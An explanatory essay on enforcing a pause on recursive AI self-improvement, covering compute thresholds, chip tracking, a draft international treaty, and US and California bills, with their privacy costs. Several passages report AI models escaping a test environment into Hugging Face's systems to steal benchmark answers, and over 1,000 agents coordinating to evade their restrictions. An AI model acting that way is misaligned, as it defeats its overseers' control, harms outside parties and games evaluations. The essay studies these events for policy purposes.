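# Enforcing a pause on AI self-improvement: monitoring private computing and its cost in privacy

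## What self-improving AI is, and what a pause would have to stop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. It became a practical question in 2026, when leading AI companies reported how much of their development work their models now do. Several proposals would pause recursive self-improvement. A pause is a legally binding stop or limit on a kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions.

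Much of the work a pause would have to stop looks ordinary, since it consists of programming and running tests, often on rented computers. The inspectors enforcing it might be able to confine themselves to a few large companies, or they might also want to check the computers of small firms and private people, depending on what the work involves and how much hardware it needs.

### The loop

One turn of the loop has four steps: propose an idea for training a better model, write the code, try the idea in small experiments, and train the successor with whatever worked. The successor then takes over the proposing. At present people and AI systems share these steps unevenly. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May.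 Claude also runs experiments well once somebody has fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 the average speed-up was about 3×, and by April 2026 it was about 52×. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. (The company warns against reading the 52 as a real-world gain, since the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code contains.)

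People still lead in choosing what to work on. In April 2026, Anthropic published one project in which AI agents designed every experiment themselves, to test whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling on that task in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

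The steps differ enormously in how much computation they need. Proposing an idea or writing code means running an existing model on text, which takes little computation per attempt, and a small experiment can also take little. Training the successor is usually the largest single computation, but most research hardware is used for other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. At the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do,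 so final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation. Still, an enforcer who watched only for final training runs would miss most of what these companies spend on developing the next model.

### Why a pause is under discussion in 2026

Favaro and Clark also argued for giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced models, so that society and safety research can catch up. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same; a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in front. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down" and thought a pause "literally impossible". He took the figures on AI-written code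 as a sign of a helpful tool, not a great leap. In the same article, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote of a "hype train" that all the big AI companies were boarding. The timing didn't help Anthropic either, since it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days before. Giansiracusa has a point about the code, and Favaro and Clark partly concede it when they write that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. The experiments with research tasks are better evidence, though they also come from Anthropic.

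On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers, 1,224 of them by the next day, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connected the letter to alarm over that breach and to the view that no company can credibly slow down by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI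 development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it understated the danger, and saw little use in security measures once self-improvement begins in earnest.

### Counting compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it, as when one of OpenAI's roughly one billion users types a question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly in half between inference and research and training combined. Many chips can do both training and inference. A model that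 writes code for its own successor is doing inference, so a rule that covered only training runs would not cover the first two steps of the loop.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second. A person doing one a second would need some thirty million years to do what the chip does in one second. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a single H100 running at full speed about 16,000 years. The research behind a new method can take far less computation. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts the total for the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design on which current language models rest, at 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same H100 could do in eleven hours.

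Chips vary in speed, so analysts measure a fleet of them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

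A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. One example is 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s running at full speed would perform in just under four months. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass this threshold, in February 2025, and that about 30 models would pass it by the start of 2027 if the trend at the time continued.

Thresholds also become outdated because of algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50, but describes the evidence as shoddy. Even at a factor of 3, a job that needs 1,000 chips today would need only about four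 chips five years from now. Small machines may not get the full gain, however. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes that help more as training runs grow could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

### Why enforcement turns to hardware

Ideas and code leave few outward traces. People can share an idea in conversation and carry a training program on a memory stick. Even training is hard to detect from outside. Anthropic, comparing the problem with arms control, wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

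Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all specialised AI chips, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A large cluster also needs a building, cooling and a grid connection. The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and represents about $35 billion of capital. Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and permit records, and others could do the same.

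This works less well for smaller clusters, and it doesn't show what the chips it finds are used for, so inspectors would still have to investigate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller language-model companies, recommender systems, biology and robotics.

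### What a rule can forbid

A rule can forbid an activity, a quantity of compute, or a system with certain capabilities. People tend to conflate these in public debate, but an inspector would have to look in different places to enforce each kind of rule.

The clearest call for a capability rule is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, with over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. To enforce that, inspectors would need access to models, time to test them, and knowledge of every model a company holds, including those it never sells. For example, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI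 had no plans to release. A test can establish that a system has a forbidden capability only once the system exists, so a capability rule also needs an earlier trigger for stopping the work.

An activity rule would forbid letting AI systems conduct AI research, either at all or without human review. To detect a breach, inspectors would have to go through logs, code histories and experiment records, and question staff, to establish who or what decided to run each experiment, because counting chips would not reveal it. One US bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request related figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Lawmakers would also have to decide where programming help ends and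 self-improvement begins, which is difficult when Claude writes four-fifths of Anthropic's code under human direction. The evidence would be in the company's own records.

A compute rule leaves the least to an inspector's judgement. Barnett describes two versions. A FLOP cap limits how many operations someone may run in a given period, for instance 10²¹ a month, or about twelve days' work for one H100. To check it, the inspector needs a record of use, either from a central cloud service that allocates the computing or from an on-chip mechanism that counts operations and can enforce a limit. A hardware cap limits the chips someone may own and use. Barnett's example is a cap of 5,000 trillion operations a second, which allows five H100s. To check this one, the inspector needs a registry of chips and a way to confirm where each one is.

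Neither version requires anyone to read the research, which is much of the appeal. But compute is only a proxy for what people fear. A harmless biology model could exceed the cap while a consequential experiment stayed under it, and with algorithmic progress a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year. Even so, people who tried to make a pause concrete settled on compute. Scott Alexander, summarising a 2023 debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found some agreement that governments would ban models above a certain level of training compute, such as GPT-4's, and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips.

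### Private compute

How far such monitoring reaches depends on who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Other owners, including leading AI companies such as xAI, had nearly six million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Private compute is the hardware owned by anyone other than the leading AI companies and the large cloud providers. It includes the graphics cards in home computers, which counts of data-centre chips leave out.

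Private computing varies widely in scale. A small company or a university might keep a few hundred AI chips in its own machine room, which would cost several million dollars and leave a trail of invoices and conspicuous electricity bills. A single server with eight such chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars and fits in a cupboard. The smallest setup is a home computer with one graphics card. Rented machines are different because rules can apply to the provider. MiniMax, for example, does all its research on cloud services, so a know-your-customer rule, which requires providers to verify their customers' identities, could reach it without anyone visiting its offices.

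Less than a year after capabilities appear at the frontier, they reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on a personal computer, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Running such a model is much easier than training a better one, and how much of the self-improvement loop a small machine could carry out is in dispute. People who would restrict only the leading companies would leave everyone else's computers alone, from home machines to larger clusters. Advocates of an international halt would have to cover at least the larger clusters, and opponents of any pause suspect that enforcement would extend to smaller machines. Alexander expected a ban to lose political support first, because ordinary people who dislike AI enough to back one would drop it once it interfered with "their laptops or gaming rigs".

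## The case for an international halt covering chips and research

The most detailed plan for an international halt would leave those laptops alone, at least at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems.

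Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators refuse risks hundreds of times smaller. They would set limits in advance, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want the halt to come before AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems would offset any limit on hardware by finding more efficient algorithms. They argue that the halt has to be worldwide because, by their estimate, an American pause might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

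### Limits on training and chips

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a five-hundredth of what Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 used, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so Scher and colleagues don't propose to withdraw them, but they would cap further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

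For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present. Coalition staff would get supervised access to all the training code and data, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. This is a lot of exposure for a medium-sized company. The commentary mentions that staff might see health records, banking data and trade secrets, and calls for access logs and protection against copying. Officials could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission.

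Inspectors can check limits like these only if they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Owners would retain ownership of their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are, with inspectors and instruments checking what the chips are doing. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, and would perhaps be compensated.

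States would look for the biggest clusters first. Scher and colleagues give a timetable, along with the time each size of cluster would need to reach the two thresholds:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for locating all clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
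| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

Each deadline is close to the time a banned run would take on a cluster near the bottom of its size band. Larger clusters in the band could finish well before the deadline. A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish in about 31 hours, but the authorities would have until day 10 to find it. The draft is also inconsistent about the last stage. Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, while the appendix on locating chips allows two years. Two years seems more realistic, since satellites can't help find clusters that small and investigators would depend on declarations, sales records, sting operations and informers. Scher and colleagues expect the 16-chip limit to be "challenging".

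New chips are easier to track because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and two or three firms dominate the memory they need. Coalition staff would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site and approve every later transfer. A broken chip would count as working until they had certified its destruction. States would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips totaling more than one H100-equivalent, in case somebody was assembling an undeclared cluster. The hardware rules go no further into private purchases. The draft does not require a register of all such chips, because Scher and colleagues don't expect many to be missing once states have catalogued the clusters.

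Members would not sell AI chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement. If they found that any country, member or not, was heading for superintelligence, they could use sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres.

### Why the ban extends to research

The hardware rules leave a large gap. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind the Transformer needed 1/250 of the compute that the agreement would let anyone use unsupervised. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. A small group could make another discovery that large on exempt machines, and later training runs would then need less hardware.

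Even without a breakthrough, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary algorithmic progress to shrink the smallest cluster worth monitoring by a factor of three each year. If this trend continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. Researchers might also find a route to powerful AI other than deep learning that didn't need many chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself, though they admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

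Article VIII restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The commentary suggests that it might also have to cover consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Research on applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the coalition's technical staff would classify restricted research as either controlled, which states would monitor, or prohibited, which they would have to prevent. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing, supervising or teaching prohibited research. Both a company that used a new training method and a lecturer who explained it to a class could therefore be breaking the law.

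### The people under watch

Each country would need an agency that knows the researchers working near the restricted fields, tells them what is prohibited, and punishes those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, and would track where they are employed. They would also embed auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research.

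Scher and colleagues rely heavily on whistleblowers. People in a secret project might well fear superintelligence themselves, so the draft is meant to make it safe for them to talk. Under the draft, confidentiality agreements could not stop an employee, contractor or supplier from reporting a violation. States would have to protect informants and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum.

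How many people this would affect depends on what counts as working near a restricted field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The most relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. The proposal targets the first group. But a doctoral student who makes medical-imaging models cheaper to train is arguably close to restricted research too, and there are many more such students than engineers at OpenAI.

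The agreement monitors researchers instead of the owners of gaming computers. This would put far fewer people under watch than inspecting home machines, but officials would learn more about each of them. Interviewers ask what a person has been thinking about and with whom, which is more intrusive than a chip register of what somebody owns and where it is. The mildest precedent in the commentary is a centre set up in 1994 that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, which kept them out of the market for weapons expertise. The harshest option, raised in a footnote, is that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

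Private owners would be safe from inspection only while the research ban held. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative kind of AI without intelligence services noticing. If such work succeeded, states would face pressure to lower the 16-chip limit, which the draft already allows, giving eight chips as an example. Owners of small clusters could then be monitored as well as the researchers.

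A more immediate difficulty is that the plan is designed to detect research by humans. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the models of August 2025, which "don't obviously seem capable enough" to bring superintelligence closer through inference alone. They say governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means, once models can substantially automate AI development. Anthropic's April 2026 project, in which agents designed the experiments, doesn't prove that models can do this yet, because it covered one problem with a clear score. But it suggests that an agreement signed now would need to include monitoring of what people ask their models to do, which interviews with scientists would not reveal.

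### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and there might be no way to remove them. A halt would give countries time to decide how to govern superintelligence before it exists. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that the new powers be narrow, transparent and under multilateral control.

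The comparison is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but less so to those who expect slow progress or several rival companies with similar systems, because the surveillance might then be the greater danger. It also compares the agreement with an unrestrained race, although a rule confined to the leading companies would, if it worked, prevent the same concentration of power while monitoring far fewer people.

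The safeguards also look weaker in the articles than in the reply. At first, multilateral control would mean control by the American and Chinese governments. Each can veto the other's proposals, which is a real check on expansion. But the technical staff may not withhold any information from either government, so each would receive what inspectors had learned about the other's researchers. The head of the technical staff could widen the definition of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. A developer who broke the training limits without authorisation would be presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Researchers could ask for a ruling on where the boundary lies, but only states could bring a dispute. A researcher's home government could also oversee the interviews, officially to prevent misconduct, so a Chinese scientist who knew about a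 secret state project would probably not mention it.

The legal precedents also raise problems for a halt on research. Courts have never clearly tested whether the US rule that makes nuclear-weapons information secret from the moment someone creates it is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Arms-export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996, and the same kind of cryptography now protects ordinary payments and messages. Still, a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify a great deal of lost liberty. This argument depends on that estimate, because the safeguards do little to support the argument.

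### Bostrom and near-universal surveillance

Scher and colleagues want to avoid monitoring home computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a case in which a society might have to accept something like it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Some of the millions of people able to make one would have done so, and cities could not have survived.

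Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. A society facing a danger as easy to build as the home-made bomb would need police to intercept almost every attempt if it could neither suppress the knowledge nor change everyone's motives. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious.

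Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it is one reason for surveillance, and people would have to weigh it against the risk that a government uses the system to entrench a tyranny. Building the capacity is enough to create some of that risk, whatever its builders intend. To reduce it, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need.

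Whether Bostrom's argument applies to self-improving AI depends on how easy the dangerous version is to build. If Scher and colleagues are right that frontier development takes thousands of chips, it is now much harder than building Bostrom's hypothetical bomb from glass and a battery. They expect it to become easier if research continues, and their ban on research is meant to keep it from becoming as easy as in his example. If the ban failed, governments would have to choose between accepting the danger and monitoring everyone's computers. Scher and colleagues call such monitoring undesirable, but they don't say which they would choose.

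### A ban in one country: the Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a halt that one legislature could enact. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors cited recent cases in which AI systems hacked into other companies. They also described more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and coordinated to evade their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

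*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part seems to have narrowed by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds" human ability. That change would matter a good deal, because AI systems will probably match people at most tasks before they surpass them.

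The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but show a "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the first trait on the list is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which directly concerns self-improvement. Other traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

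In November the libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the sponsors' statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. People could argue about whether a doubling is a great acceleration, but Reason notes that the word "automate" has no such qualification. The bill bans any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

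Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, Roll Call reported, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is about the leading ones. The sponsors could accept the charge, since their reason for acting is that present systems are already dangerous. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies would have a way to make existing models comply. Engineers would still have to guess what "could lead to" covers. The guess would be risky because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, but when asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill.

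Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, could see arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country. Scher and colleagues' estimate that a lone American pause would gain about six months supports his objection to acting alone. The bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, but President Trump has denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

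The bill's sponsors have said much less about enforcement than Scher and colleagues. Developers would submit plans before they start and get approval before they deploy, and the department would monitor frontier systems throughout. That could work for companies the department already knows about, but the sponsors' summary includes no method for finding anyone else. The ban applies to every person, and Reason reports that it covers possessing a system with a precursor trait as well as developing, funding or deploying one. Read literally, it would apply to someone who keeps an open-weight model with such a trait on a home computer. To find that person, the department would need the kind of monitoring that Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid.

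## The case for restricting only the leading AI companies

Scher and colleagues would have governments spend years looking for clusters of a few dozen chips. Other proposals from 2026 would regulate only the leading AI companies, which would make that search unnecessary.

Supporters of restricting only the leading companies can argue that a developer needs a very large number of chips, researchers who know what to try, and a model good enough to do much of the work before self-improvement goes quickly. Few companies have all of these. OpenAI alone has more than 100,000 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors would know which buildings to visit and whose records to read, and nobody would have to register a graphics card. The loss of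 privacy would fall mainly on those employees and their companies, because outsiders could examine the employees' work and the companies' trade secrets.

Such a rule could also take effect sooner than a treaty. California and New York have had AI safety laws since 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first to require third-party safety auditors, according to a release from the California State Senate. Speed matters if the danger is close. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. It also quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". If Christiano is right, a law binding five companies next spring would do more good than a treaty binding everybody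 several years later.

### Khanna's bill: a ban until an agency approves

The strictest of these proposals is the Human Control Over AI Act from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. He gave CNBC a summary of the bill in late September. He had not yet introduced it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026), so its final wording may differ from the summary.

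The bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement, along with any model that alters its own basic goals or the controls people use to contain it or shut it down. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license training and deployment, and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency, so company managers could not control what the government hears. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

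Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or if they knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. The penalty for disabling logs may be the most useful part of the bill, because it would be hard to prove that a particular experiment was self-improvement and much easier to prove that someone had switched off the logs.

The summary leaves unclear who the ban covers. The agency would focus on four companies, but the ban applies to a kind of model, and Meta, which is not one of the four, also trains advanced models. If the ban applied to everybody, the agency would need a way to find violators outside the companies it audits, a problem the Sanders-Casar bill shares. The summary also leaves open how much a model must do before it counts as improving itself. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code while people choose the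 problems. A court could decide that this isn't self-improvement, and the ban would then stop very little of what companies do now. A broader reading would shut down most of their research until the agency had hired its staff and written its rules.

Khanna said he drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, and not on what AI executives had asked for. Like those who drafted the treaty, he doesn't expect a purely American rule to be enough. The bill calls for the administration to seek enforceable agreements and to use targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI.

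### California's speed limit

A California bill would let self-improvement continue at a limited rate. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. His *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* says the aim is to make safety keep pace with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits". The bill's sponsors are Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

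Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power companies could devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Companies would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much compute went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review the compute limit and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them, and he is still working out what the evaluation would cost.

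The next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described a weaker bill, in which the emergency office could impose limits after an official finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay the internal use of new models, or make developers devote a set percentage of their compute to reducing risks. It might also have to try alternatives with the companies first.

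Whether the cap applies automatically or only after officials make a finding matters more than its size. An automatic cap would bind companies from the day the law took effect. If officials had to make a finding first, research would continue at full speed while they gathered evidence and the companies disputed it. Evidence such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before could support a finding. But METR had unusual access, and in most cases officials would have to rely on the monthly reports for evidence.

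California can already sue AI companies without such a law. In November, Bonta's office sued OpenAI over the models that escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks. A lawsuit can punish a company and might deter others, but it comes after the breach. Monthly reports could help officials notice a problem earlier, if the companies knew about it themselves.

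Becker's bill has some support from the top of the state government. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap self-improvement and to order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom's plan is broader in that it would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.

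Other Californian bills from the same week are easy to confuse with Becker's. Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on self-improving AI, in a package that would also create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another of his measures would have outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously, under a system established by an earlier law. The earlier law is probably his own SB 813, which set up a framework for third-party assessments, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported that another bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend state rules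 to more companies. McNerney's pause would ban all self-improvement while it lasted, so it would depend even more than Becker's cap on the definition of self-improvement.

### What counts towards the cap

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in a month, and the cap on self-improvement is 20%. Neither figure comes from the bill. The breakdown below is also illustrative, but it roughly follows Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, in which customers use about half the compute and final training uses a small part of the rest.

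| Use of compute | Units | Reason to count it | Reason not to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 45 | Some customers are doing AI research | It is the lab's product |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run | 12 | AI is doing the research | A person set the goal |
| Experiments that people design and AI codes | 13 | AI did much of the work | People made the decisions |
| Training data that the current model writes for its successor | 10 | One model is helping to build the next | The data also improves existing products |
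| The successor's final training run | 5 | It produces the more capable model | Engineers are in charge of it |
| Improving a coding product | 6 | The lab's own researchers use it | Customers pay for it |
| Safety research, partly by AI agents | 9 | The methods may also make models more capable | Its purpose is to reduce risk |

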